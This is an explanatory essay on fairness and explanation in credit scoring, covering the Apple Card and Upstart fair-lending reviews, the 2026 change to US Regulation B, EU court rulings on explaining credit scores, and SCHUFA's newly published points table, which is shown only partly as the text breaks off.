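For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services asked Goldman Sachs to explain its decision for each person who had sent the department a discrimination complaint. In every case, the bank could identify the factors it had used, such as credit score, debts, income, card utilisation and missed payments, and all of them were lawful to use. The department also ran a regression on the bank's data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the department found no evidence of intentional discrimination or unlawful disparate impact.

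Many of the couples had assumed that sharing their finances entitled them to the same terms, but each spouse has a separate credit file. Sometimes only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one had several cards and a credit line while the other had a single card. Apple Card also did not allow authorised users, who can spend on someone else's account without a credit check, so each spouse had to apply alone.

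The regression would have detected a bank giving women lower limits than men with the same files. But it compares only people whose files are alike, so it could not detect a gap that arises because women's files show less credit history, for example because couples put the mortgage in the husband's name. The report doesn't give approval rates or average limits by sex, so readers can't tell whether there was such a gap. The department accepts that lawful scoring can perpetuate past discrimination, and gives the example of payday loans, which are small, short-term and expensive. Payday lenders seldom report repaid loans, but unpaid ones often appear in credit files, so a borrower with no bank nearby can lose points for defaulting and gain none for paying on time.

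The department was more critical of how the bank dealt with its customers. Goldman Sachs was under pressure to meet a launch date and seemed unprepared for its complex model to produce results that surprised people. In June 2020 the bank and Apple introduced Path to Apple Card, which gives some refused applicants step-by-step instructions, such as paying down card debt, and approves those who complete them. By the time of the report, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had succeeded. The programme helps people qualify under the bank's existing policy, but it can't show whether that policy puts a group at a disadvantage.

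### Accurate letters and a low ratio

The disparate impact ratio is one group's approval rate divided by another's. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply to a lender that uses a scorecard. The lender approves 400 from the first group and 600 from the second, so the ratio is 40% ÷ 60%, or 0.67. Everyone it refused scored below the pass mark, and each of the 1,000 refusal letters correctly lists the features on which the applicant fell furthest short. "Age of oldest account" appears in 400 of the 600 letters to the first group and 150 of the 400 letters to the second.

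Neither an applicant with one of these letters nor a regulator with all 1,000 could work out the ratio, because the letters leave out the people the lender approved. If the regulator knew each person's group, the letters would provide a clue, since account age appears in two thirds of the first group's refusals and three eighths of the second's. But the regulator would still need to know how well account age predicts default, and whether a different scorecard could predict it equally well with a smaller gap. Conversely, a lender could approve 60% of both groups and send every refused applicant the wrong reasons.

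The ratio can also mislead. Approval rates of 95% and 98% give a ratio of 0.97, which looks reassuring, although the first group's refusal rate is two and a half times the second's. With only 20 applicants in each group, approving 8 from the first and 12 from the second gives 0.67 again, but chance could easily produce that difference.

### The Upstart complaint and the monitor's tests

Upstart's platform uses machine learning to approve and price personal loans for banks and investors. Its model includes information about applicants' education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that people who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students were charged more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. That December, the company agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the civil rights law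 firm Relman Colfax test its model as an independent monitor.

Before the testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by the average admission-test scores of their incoming students and used graduates' average income instead. It also adjusted the figures for minority-serving colleges, which it defines as those where at least 80% of students belong to the same racial group. It did this by comparing each one with the average for such colleges. Suppose that average is $40,000, and the average for all other colleges is $50,000. A minority-serving college whose graduates average $44,000 is 10% above its group's average, so the model treats it like a college outside the group whose graduates average $55,000. This adjustment may well make the feature fairer, but it makes the feature harder to explain. An applicant who reads "graduate income at your college" in a letter would not guess that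 it means income relative to a particular set of colleges.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes separate tests for proxies and for disparate impact. In the proxy test, the monitor looked for features that predict default solely or largely because they correlate with a protected trait. It found none that was likely to work this way for race, national origin or sex. Some features could predict whether an applicant was 62 or older, but the monitor did not find sufficient evidence that this was why they predicted default. The monitor could not rule out proxies altogether because it tested features one at a time, whereas a machine-learning model combines them, and a combination may carry information about race even if no single feature does.

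In the disparate impact test, the monitor compared approval rates without adjusting for creditworthiness, because even a legitimate criterion may have a less discriminatory alternative. New York's comparison was narrower and covered people with equivalent files. The monitor investigated further if the ratio of a group's approval rate to the comparison group's was below 0.90 and the gap was too large to be plausibly due to chance. US employment regulators use a looser rule of thumb of 0.80. In data from both 2021 and early 2022, only Black applicants had a ratio below 0.90, but the public reports omit the exact figure. For interest rates, the monitor divided the difference between group averages by the standard deviation, and no group's result exceeded the monitor's threshold of 0.30.

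A low ratio doesn't prove a violation, because the lender may be able to justify its model. But under the traditional US test, even a justified model may be unlawful if another model would serve the same business need with a smaller gap (a "less discriminatory alternative"). National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities* quotes the company's view that such gaps are "an industry-wide challenge" resulting from decades of racial inequities. That may be true, but it doesn't show whether Upstart could have used a less discriminatory model.

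### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

To find a less discriminatory alternative, the monitor's program tried many combinations of Upstart's features and training settings. It retrained the model each time and recorded the error and the approval ratios. This search goes further than deleting the few features that contribute most to a gap. Deleting those features made FinRegLab's models less accurate without making them significantly fairer. The monitor would not recommend an alternative that created a substantial new disparity for another group, such as women or older applicants. The monitor's report focuses on two candidates.

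| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | All groups at 0.90 or above |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The error measure covers both default and early repayment, because investors lose interest payments when a borrower repays early. Model 2 predicted default alone practically as well as Upstart's model. Model 4 missed more of the people who would default, but wrongly flagged fewer of those who would repay. The profit figures are based on the assumption that Upstart's model predicts borrowers' behaviour correctly. But it seemed to overestimate default, and some of the people it refused would have repaid, so the real losses could be smaller.

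The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was complete. Even a completely faithful explanation of the original model could not have shown that Model 2 was possible, so the monitor had to build Model 2 and measure its results.

### How much accuracy a lender must give up

According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations. The exception was the standard for deciding whether an alternative model is accurate enough, and the two sides were still at an impasse over it when the monitorship ended.

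In an invented example, the monitor and Upstart both test the models on five separate parts of the data. The existing model's errors are 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, and the alternative's are 85, 95, 105, 115 and 125. The existing model's errors average 100, with a standard error of about 7 because they vary so much. The monitor would treat any average up to 107 as comparable, so it would accept the alternative, which averages 105. Upstart would compare the models part by part, find the alternative worse by 5 points every time, and reject it.

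Upstart's method is better for deciding which model is more accurate, since comparing both models on the same data removes much of the noise. But a consistent difference can still be too small to matter. In one experiment, the monitor trained a baseline model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. The monitor advised some caution, because it had used the later loans when choosing which features to drop.

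But the tolerance under the monitor's standard oddly depends on how much testing the lender does. For Upstart's model, it was 10 points with five parts and would have been about 5 points with fifteen. A limit based on the lender's own behaviour makes more sense. Relman Colfax reports that some lenders don't rebuild a model until its accuracy has fallen by a set amount, such as 5%, and apply the same limit to alternative models. A lender that tolerates such a loss in ordinary use can't easily call it unacceptable in a model that would narrow a racial gap.

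Upstart replied that it differs from a bank because it depends on outside investors who are very sensitive to accuracy. It also said that its stricter approach can still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this claim. The monitor worried that a lender demanding equal accuracy would rarely adopt an alternative, since it has already optimised its existing model for accuracy, and that elaborate testing could then become "window-dressing". The law did not settle the dispute, as some courts have asked for an "equally effective" alternative and others for one that serves the lender's needs. Relman Colfax knew of no case directly comparable to Upstart's.

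### Earnest and the default rates of colleges

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, over another model that used information about colleges. Her office alleged that Earnest's model for refinancing loans had used the "cohort default rate" of the applicant's college, which measures how often its former students default on federal student loans. The office said that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants in approvals and loan terms, and that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact.

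The office also alleged that Earnest had sent inaccurate refusal letters, but accurate letters would have solved only part of the problem. A letter could clearly and accurately give "default rate at your college" as a reason for refusal. The applicant would then know that the lender had judged them partly by whether other former students had repaid their loans, but could not change that rate. The letter would not show how the feature affected other applicants, or whether the model would be less accurate without it. The settlement therefore also requires Earnest to carry out fair-lending tests.

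### A readable model with an unequal result

Customers could not read Goldman Sachs's or Upstart's model, but a readable one would not necessarily have been fairer. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared several models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, with a default rate of 15.2% within twelve months. Logistic regression, a readable model, had an AUC of 0.734, meaning it ranked the defaulter as riskier in about 73% of pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. It used no sensitive traits, yet its disparate impact ratio for a marginalised ethnic and socioeconomic group was 0.67. A neural network was more accurate, with an AUC of 0.792, but less fair by this measure, with a ratio of 0.58.

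Differences in default rates could account for some of this gap, so Alcarva also measured the equal-opportunity difference, which compares approval rates only among people who repay. For logistic regression it was −0.165, meaning that among people who repay, the approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower for the marginalised group than for everyone else.

Reweighing, which changes how much each past loan counts in training, raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 1.1 points (0.011 on the scale above). Suppose a group makes up 20% of borrowers, and 85% of all borrowers repaid. If repayment were unrelated to group, 17% of the records would belong to group members who repaid and 3% to members who defaulted. If the actual shares are 15% and 5%, reweighing multiplies the weight of the repaid records by 17/15, or 1.13, and the weight of the defaulted records by 3/5, or 0.6. The model then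 learns from data in which the group has the same default rate as everyone else.

Alcarva also tried adversarial debiasing, in which a second model is trained to predict an applicant's group from the first model's output, and training penalises the first model when those predictions are correct. The resulting model had a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765, making it more accurate than the ordinary logistic regression and much more equal across groups. Upstart told its monitor that it would use a version of this method when a ratio falls below 0.80.

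In this study, how readable a model was had little to do with whether its results were equal. A readable model makes it easier to notice a suspicious feature and ask why it is there. But changes in training narrowed the gap, and those changes require data on each borrower's group. US lenders generally can't ask applicants for cards or personal loans about their race, so Upstart's monitor had to use estimates. The study covers a single lender, and neural networks won't always produce wider gaps than logistic regression.

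### The 2026 change to Regulation B

US lenders now have less legal reason to look for such improvements. Regulation B included an "effects test" from 1977 until the CFPB removed it in July 2026. The test was based on *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 employment case in which the Supreme Court ruled that a neutral job requirement could be unlawful because of its effects. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) quotes the old commentary, under which a practice with a disproportionately negative effect could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not "reasonably" achieve as well by means with less disparate effects.

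The CFPB reads the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as prohibiting only intentional discrimination, and it considered the Act's language clear enough that it did not need to weigh the Act's purpose. It also gave less importance to people's reliance on the old rule. In April 2025, the president had ordered agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules and enforcement. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments, mostly opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. By then it had stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

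Opponents challenged the rule in a Washington federal court on 27 May. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) rests partly on the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits. The Alliance says the Supreme Court read that wording in *Griggs* as covering effects. It adds that Congress considered bills in 1995 and 1997 to limit the Act to intentional discrimination, and passed neither. This suggests that members of Congress knew about the broader reading, but bills fail for many reasons. Two of the four plaintiffs also have a financial interest in the outcome, since they sell fair-lending analysis and say they have lost work because of the rule. One of them, BLDS, was part of the Upstart monitor's team, and Relman Colfax is among the plaintiffs' lawyers.

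The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027 and the losing side will probably appeal. The Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB, it says, because the Act lacks the language that usually supports disparate-impact claims. Rouzer reports that the National Urban League's separate lawsuit, in a Massachusetts federal court, also challenges new limits on special purpose credit programmes. Lenders use these programmes to offer credit to disadvantaged groups, but for-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. Upstart had proposed such a programme during its talks with the monitor.

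*CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) explains that the rule mainly affects credit cards, car loans and personal loans, because the Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages. Apple Card and Upstart's loans are among the products affected. The US housing department proposed in January to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation, but NCLC argues that mortgage borrowers could still bring claims under the Fair Housing Act itself. Other borrowers could try to bring disparate-impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but they would have to persuade a court to reject the CFPB's interpretation.

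Some borrowers can still turn to state law, and NCLC counts Illinois and New York among the states with strong statutes. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may violate state law, so it could still investigate a card as it did with Apple Card in 2019. Maryland strengthened its housing law in May 2026, but a court could overturn New Jersey's new rule. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that the association sued in federal court in September, arguing that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law bars.

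A person refused a credit card is still entitled to the specific reasons, but under the amended regulation they have no claim if a neutral model produces unequal results that have no good justification.

Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve warned about proxies in November 2026. Regulation B now prohibits only intentional proxies, whereas the Upstart monitor's test depended on why a feature predicts default, regardless of what its designers intended. A machine-learning program may select a proxy from hundreds of features without anyone noticing. An explanation tool could show how much that feature contributes to a score, but the contribution is the same whether or not the lender meant to discriminate. To prove intent, an applicant or regulator would probably need the lender's internal records, such as emails or test results showing both that staff knew what the feature did and why they kept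 it.

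## Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what European law says a refused customer must be told

A US lender can list the principal reasons for a refusal without describing how any of them affected the decision. European Union law entitles a refused customer to more, but the customer usually has to ask for it. The leading case on how much explanation they can ask for began with an Austrian mobile phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

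### The phone contract

A phone company refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her creditworthiness too low. She asked the agency to explain the assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Leibniz Institute for Financial Research SAFE, reports that she later obtained a score indicating very good credit standing. The agency would not explain how it had produced the original score, citing Austrian rules that protect trade secrets.

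The two scores contradicted each other, and she had no way to find out why. The agency might have used wrong data or a different formula, or it might have confused her with someone else. A general description of credit scoring would not have helped her work out which of these had happened.

She won her case in Austria but still got no explanation. The data protection authority ordered the agency to provide one, and in 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the agency had broken the law. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, decided that the agency had already disclosed enough. She challenged this decision before the Administrative Court in Vienna, which asked the EU's Court of Justice what the agency had to disclose.

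### What the Court required

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice ruled that this means an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show the person which of their data the company used and how. The Court reasoned that the right exists so that people can state their point of view and contest the decision, as Article 22 allows.

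The Court said it is not enough for a company to hand over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or to describe every step of the computation in detail. The company also can't excuse itself by saying that the computation is too complicated to explain.

How much the ruling excludes depends on the model. A customer who received the four-row scorecard with their own bands marked could follow the complete calculation. A complete description of several hundred boosted trees would run to many pages, and nobody could use it. The ruling does not require lenders to use interpretable models, but a lender with a scorecard can comply much more easily.

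A description of the model as a whole would not be enough either. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes earlier decisions in which an Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required only aggregate weights, meaning how much each factor counts across all cases. On the scorecard, payment record has the greatest weight, with 60 of the 195 available points. But the applicant with 90 points lost only 25 points on payment record and 40 on card utilisation, so the aggregate weights would lead them to focus on the wrong factor. The Court's words "actually applied" are hard to reconcile with an explanation that is identical for every customer.

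### How different data would have changed the result

The Court suggested that a national court might find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Bauer and colleagues conclude that the Court had in mind a counterfactual explanation of the individual case. This is a reasonable reading, although the Court offered this form of explanation to the Vienna court as an option and did not require it.

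In 2025 a Bavarian court ordered a credit agency to state, for each item of data, what score the customer would have received without it. If removing similar items one at a time made no difference, the agency had to state the score without the whole group. Suppose a model deducts 25 points from anyone with an unpaid bill, and a customer with 90 points has two. Removing either bill leaves the score at 90, which would make it seem that neither mattered, but removing both raises it to 115. The grouping rule solves this problem for similar items, but not for a penalty that either of two different items can trigger.

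Such statements have an advantage over Shapley values, because the agency can produce them by running the model again with the changed data. The statement about the unpaid bills is exactly true of the model, and the agency doesn't have to choose a comparison group. But it still has to choose a substitute for anything it can't delete, such as the customer's age.

It is also unclear whether the agency must explain the score or the refusal. Suppose the agency runs the scorecard and the phone company sets the pass mark of 140. The agency can truthfully tell the customer that they would have scored 130 with much lower card utilisation. But if it doesn't know the pass mark, it can't tell them that the phone company would still have refused them.

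### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied customers access to information when disclosing it would endanger a business or trade secret. The Court ruled that a member state can't decide between access and secrecy in advance like this. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see.

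This procedure helps when a model is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. An official can examine the formula and check whether the company's explanation is true, without revealing the formula to competitors. The procedure helps less when a model is too complex to follow, because an official who receives a model made of several hundred decision trees has to choose among the same tools as the bank's own validators. It is also slow for a dispute over a phone contract. A customer has to complain or sue before anyone independent looks at the information, and in the Austrian case more than five years passed between the Federal Administrative Court's ruling and the one in Luxembourg.

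### When a score is itself a decision

The right to this explanation depends on Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Credit agencies used to argue that they only supplied a number, and that the bank or phone company made the decision.

The Court rejected this argument on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21, which concerned SCHUFA, the main German credit agency. SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report from vzbv, the German federation of consumer organisations. A woman who could not get a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. According to IHK Saarland, a regional chamber of commerce, she received several replies but still could not understand how SCHUFA had calculated it. She complained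 to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who considered the replies sufficient and declined to act. The administrative court in Wiesbaden then referred the case to the Court of Justice.

The Court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. This places the duty to explain on the agency, which knows how it calculated the score. Without this ruling, nobody would have to explain the score. Blasek (2025) shows in a diagram how the bank refuses to explain because it has made no automated decision of its own, while the agency provides only general information about how it creates scores.

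Article 22 generally prohibits solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the ruling, an agency whose scores are decisive must therefore meet one of these exceptions.

The words "draws strongly" left room for disagreement. The appeal court in Bamberg took a narrow view in a preliminary order of January 2026. According to the headnote of OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), the automated decision must take direct legal effect without anyone else exercising their own judgement, and creating or passing on a score is not enough. In a June 2026 judgment reproduced on gesetzefinden.at (2026), Austria's highest administrative court treats a score as a decision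 if it is decisive for what a third party does.

### The German judgment of 21 October 2026

A customer also has to prove that the score was decisive, but only the company that refused them knows how much weight it gave the score. Germany's Federal Court of Justice addressed this problem in four cases against SCHUFA.

The claimants had asked SCHUFA about their data in 2023. According to Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, the tables they received listed scores, rating grades, the estimated chance that the person would meet their obligations, and the types of data used and the default risk attached to each. SCHUFA also listed the scores it had sent to companies in the previous twelve months. The claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the scores, and asked it to pay the legal costs they had incurred before suing.

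The regional courts dismissed their claims, but the higher regional court in Dresden partly ruled for them and ordered SCHUFA to disclose more. *SCHUFA-Score* (Bergmann, 2026) reports that the Federal Court set aside the parts of those rulings that went against SCHUFA and returned the cases to Dresden, because the judges there had not sufficiently examined whether there had been an automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects. SCHUFA must explain a score only if it was decisive for something with serious consequences, such as the refusal of a contract.

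Under the Federal Court's ruling, courts will presume that a SCHUFA score was decisive if SCHUFA sent it to a company and the company decided against the customer soon afterwards. Suppose a customer's list shows that SCHUFA sent a score to a phone company on 3 May, and the company's refusal is dated 5 May. The customer doesn't have to show how the company weighed the score. *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that, according to the court's press release, the information SCHUFA sent in 2023 is insufficient if a claimant has this right.

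In their headlines, Nicolas calls the judgment a win for the data collectors, while Bergmann says it strengthens the right to information. SCHUFA won the appeal, but the presumption will probably help more people than the result harms. The judgment is of little use to a customer who wants to understand a score before applying for anything, because they have no refusal to cite.

The Federal Court did not decide how detailed the explanation must be. The Dresden court will have to decide this if it finds that the claimants were seriously affected. The claimants may first reword their requests, which the Federal Court found too imprecise. The cases concern SCHUFA's old scoring method. In March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a new score with twelve published criteria, but the old one will remain in use until the end of 2028.

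### Three European rights

Like the GDPR, the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 and the AI Act of 2024 each contain a right to an explanation, but the conditions differ.

| Right | Trigger | Content | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly serious effects. A score counts if the recipient draws strongly on it. | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and about the significance and expected consequences for the person | Since 25 May 2018 |
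| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | An assessment of creditworthiness for consumer credit that involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment from the lender, including the logic and risks of the processing; a chance to state one's view; a review of the assessment and the decision | Since 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk AI system, with legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | A clear explanation, from the organisation using the system, of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on the original timetable |

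The directive has the lowest threshold because automated processing only has to be involved, so a lender can't avoid the duty by having a loan officer approve each result. The directive also provides for a review by a person, whereas Article 15 of the GDPR provides only information. A lender that refuses someone after automated processing must tell them that it used automated processing and that they can ask for a human assessment.

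However, the directive places the duty on the lender, which may know little about a score it bought. The Court of Justice placed the GDPR duty on credit agencies partly for that reason. A bank that refuses people because of an agency's score will now need enough information from the agency to explain the logic, and would be wise to require this in its contract with the agency.

Which law helps a refused customer also depends on the product. The Austrian customer would probably gain nothing from the directive, because an ordinary phone contract with monthly charges is not a credit agreement, so she would still depend on the GDPR. If an officer refuses someone a €5,000 loan after reading the score along with other documents, the applicant can use the directive, even if the score was not decisive enough for the GDPR. The directive generally does not cover mortgages or loans above €100,000. If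 an officer refuses a mortgage after considering an AI system's output alongside other evidence, Article 86 may be the most useful of the three.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski therefore concludes that, for consumer credit, the directive takes precedence. Bauer and colleagues similarly suggest that Article 86 adds a safeguard for AI-influenced decisions that other rules would not cover. The duty falls on the "deployer", the organisation that uses the AI system under its own authority. This wording causes difficulty when one company runs the model and another makes the decision, because a phone company that only buys scores could argue that the agency is the deployer.

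### The AI Act's dates

The AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. The duties for such systems, which include documentation and human oversight, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027.

It is less clear whether people can already use Article 86. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025, which began the postponement, covered only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, the chapter of the Act that contains the duties for high-risk systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on that wording it kept its original date of 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. A lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 cannot apply to one yet. An applicant could answer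 that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which names credit scoring and is outside the postponed sections. Until a court settles this, an applicant who can use the GDPR or the directive would be safer doing so.

### Germany's own disclosure duty

Germany has had a further disclosure duty for credit scores since 20 November 2026, when the directive began to apply. The government first proposed it in 2024, as a new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act. That bill would have required anyone who produced a score to tell the person scored, on request, which data and criteria went into it, how the most influential criteria were weighted relative to each other, and what the score meant. According to a submission in the Lobbyregister des Bundestags (2025), the German parliament's register of lobbyists, the plan was suspended when the governing coalition broke up.

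Section 37a returned with the bill to implement the directive and was also meant to give credit agencies a secure legal basis after the SCHUFA ruling. Bitkom (2026), an association of technology companies, supported that aim but thought the February 2026 draft failed to achieve it. It particularly objected to an absolute ban on using address data. Such a ban would make agencies' scores somewhat less accurate, but it would remove one of the more obvious proxies for ethnic origin, and agencies would not have to explain to customers that their neighbours' debts had lowered their scores.

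A rule about weights can answer part of the question the Federal Court left open, but it has the same weakness as the aggregate weights the Amsterdam court accepted.

### Explanation or justification

Górski argues that an explanation can satisfy the law without helping the person who receives it. Developers designed tools such as SHAP and LIME to find faults in their own models. Companies that pass their output on to customers formally comply with the duty of transparency but give customers nothing they can act on, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

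The evidence comes partly from experiments in which lawyers read passages that highlighted the words with the most influence on an AI system's classification. The lawyers were unsure how to interpret the highlights. In another study, tax lawyers found that the output of explanation tools was nothing like the reasoning they were used to. These results are only indirectly relevant to credit, since a highlighted passage of legal text is harder to interpret than "your card balances are too high". But the participants were professionals, and an ordinary applicant shown a chart of log-odds contributions is unlikely to do better.

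Górski's alternative is justification. He draws on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how a scientist came upon an idea (the context of discovery) and the reasons for accepting it (the context of justification). Courts already work this way. A judge's written reasons contain the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, and nobody expects a record of the judge's mood or brain activity. A judge who relies on an expert can't simply write that the expert has decided the case. In Górski's view, a bank that relies on a credit agency's score likewise can't simply cite the score.

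In a justification to the applicant with 90 points, the bank might state that they are using most of their card limits and that past borrowers who did so defaulted more often than others with similar files. It might add that its policy takes this into account because the bank may lend only to people who are likely to repay, and that the applicant can dispute the balance or submit proof that they have paid it off. The applicant could then argue that the balance is wrong, that the comparison is unfair, or that the policy shouldn't apply to someone whose high balance resulted from one hospital bill.

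The EU's data protection authorities endorse guidelines under which a company should explain which categories of data it uses, why they are relevant, how it builds a profile and how it uses the profile in the decision. Górski also notes that Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification. In 2023 it fined a bank €300,000 for giving a customer only general information about its scoring after its program rejected the customer's credit card application. The customer had a high income and a good SCHUFA score.

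The best reply to Górski is that a justification can be convincing but false. A judge's reasons matter because a higher court can overturn a decision that is badly reasoned. By contrast, lenders generally have no duty to lend, so a customer who defeats the stated reason may still be refused. The objections with legal force are that the data are wrong or irrelevant, or that the lender discriminated. To raise them, the customer has to know which data really changed the score, which a technical explanation should show. In one of Górski's own examples, an applicant learns that the lender would have approved them if they had been 50 or younger. They can't change their age, but they now have evidence of age discrimination that a well-written justification might have left out.

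Górski partly anticipates this reply. He suggests that large language models could write justifications from the case data and the output of explanation tools, but concedes that such models can present false information as fact. He proposes supporting them with logical rules that record how experts understand the scoring system. The justifications would still have to be checked against the scoring model itself, because one that contradicts the model's behaviour would not explain what the company "actually applied", as the Court of Justice requires. The Court has also ruled that a formula alone is not enough, so the worst practices Górski criticises no longer satisfy the GDPR.

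In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya, Huber and two other researchers derived requirements for explanations from several fields of European and German law, including data protection and product liability. They concluded that each field needs explanations with different properties. They also found that existing methods don't fully meet these requirements, mainly because users can't be sure that an explanation is correct or know how confident to be in it. This is a serious objection to using SHAP or LIME output as proof in court, but it has less force against the kind of statement that the Court of Justice suggested, because an agency can check that statement directly against the model.

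Bauer and colleagues focus more on incentives. A lender knows that what it tells one customer will probably not stay confidential, so it has a reason to reveal as little as it can. They propose treating explanations as a public good, one that benefits many people but that no single customer has enough reason to pay for. A trusted intermediary between customers and scoring companies would produce reports on how the models work.

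An intermediary could examine a secret model before anyone had been refused, whereas the Court's trade secret procedure begins only with a dispute. The public-good argument is strong for reports on a whole model, because thousands of customers would benefit if someone discovered that it treated new bank accounts unreasonably. It is weaker for individual explanations, because a customer with two unpaid bills gets almost all the benefit of learning that they lowered their score by 25 points. The agency can also work out that figure more quickly than an intermediary could.

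## SCHUFA's published score: what happened when a credit agency disclosed its points table

On 17 March 2026, the credit agency SCHUFA published the whole points table for its new score, so that customers can work out how many points they lose for an unpaid bill. The European rulings on credit scores had made its earlier secrecy hard to defend. The new score is a scorecard with twelve features, which SCHUFA calls criteria.

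### The scores before March 2026

SCHUFA is a private company. Firms founded it in 1927 to tell each other how reliably their customers paid, according to the consumer guide *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026). About 11,000 companies can now request its data, including banks, shops, phone companies and energy suppliers. Landlords often want to see a SCHUFA report before they let a flat. The score is not always decisive, since banks also look at income and spending.

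Until March, SCHUFA had six scores for companies to use, one each for banks, savings banks, cooperative banks, telecommunications, retail, and mail order or online shops. Consumers who wanted to know their own score got a seventh, the Basisscore. Huertas explains in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, a note from PwC's German law firm, that the Basisscore did not match the scores that companies used. A customer with a good Basisscore could therefore be refused because of a score they had not seen. The new score replaced the Basisscore at once and is gradually replacing the six industry scores.

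Accounts differ on how many criteria the old scores used. Huertas writes of about 250 "data attributes", while Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, puts the number at around 100. BIIA, a trade association for business information companies, reports that SCHUFA chose the new twelve criteria from 250 possible ones. So 250 is probably the number of criteria available for building a score, and 100 may be the number the old scores used. This is hard to confirm because SCHUFA kept the old formulas secret.

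### The twelve criteria and one person's points

The new score runs from 100 to 999, and more points mean a better rating. Jäger lists the range of points for all twelve criteria, and SCHUFA describes most of the steps in between on its website.

Consider a hypothetical tenant who has always paid on time. They have had the same current account, with an overdraft, for 21 years and lived at the same address for 14 and a half. They have never had a credit card or a loan. Two online shops checked their record in the past year, several months apart.

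| Criterion | Maximum | What earns the maximum | Tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment problems | 264 | None on record | 264 |
| Enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 117 | None | 117 |
| Enquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 99 | None or one | 71 |
| Time at current address | 94 | 20 years | 63 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 81 | 15 years | 24 |
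| Age of oldest bank contract | 69 | 20 years | 69 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 66 | None | 66 |
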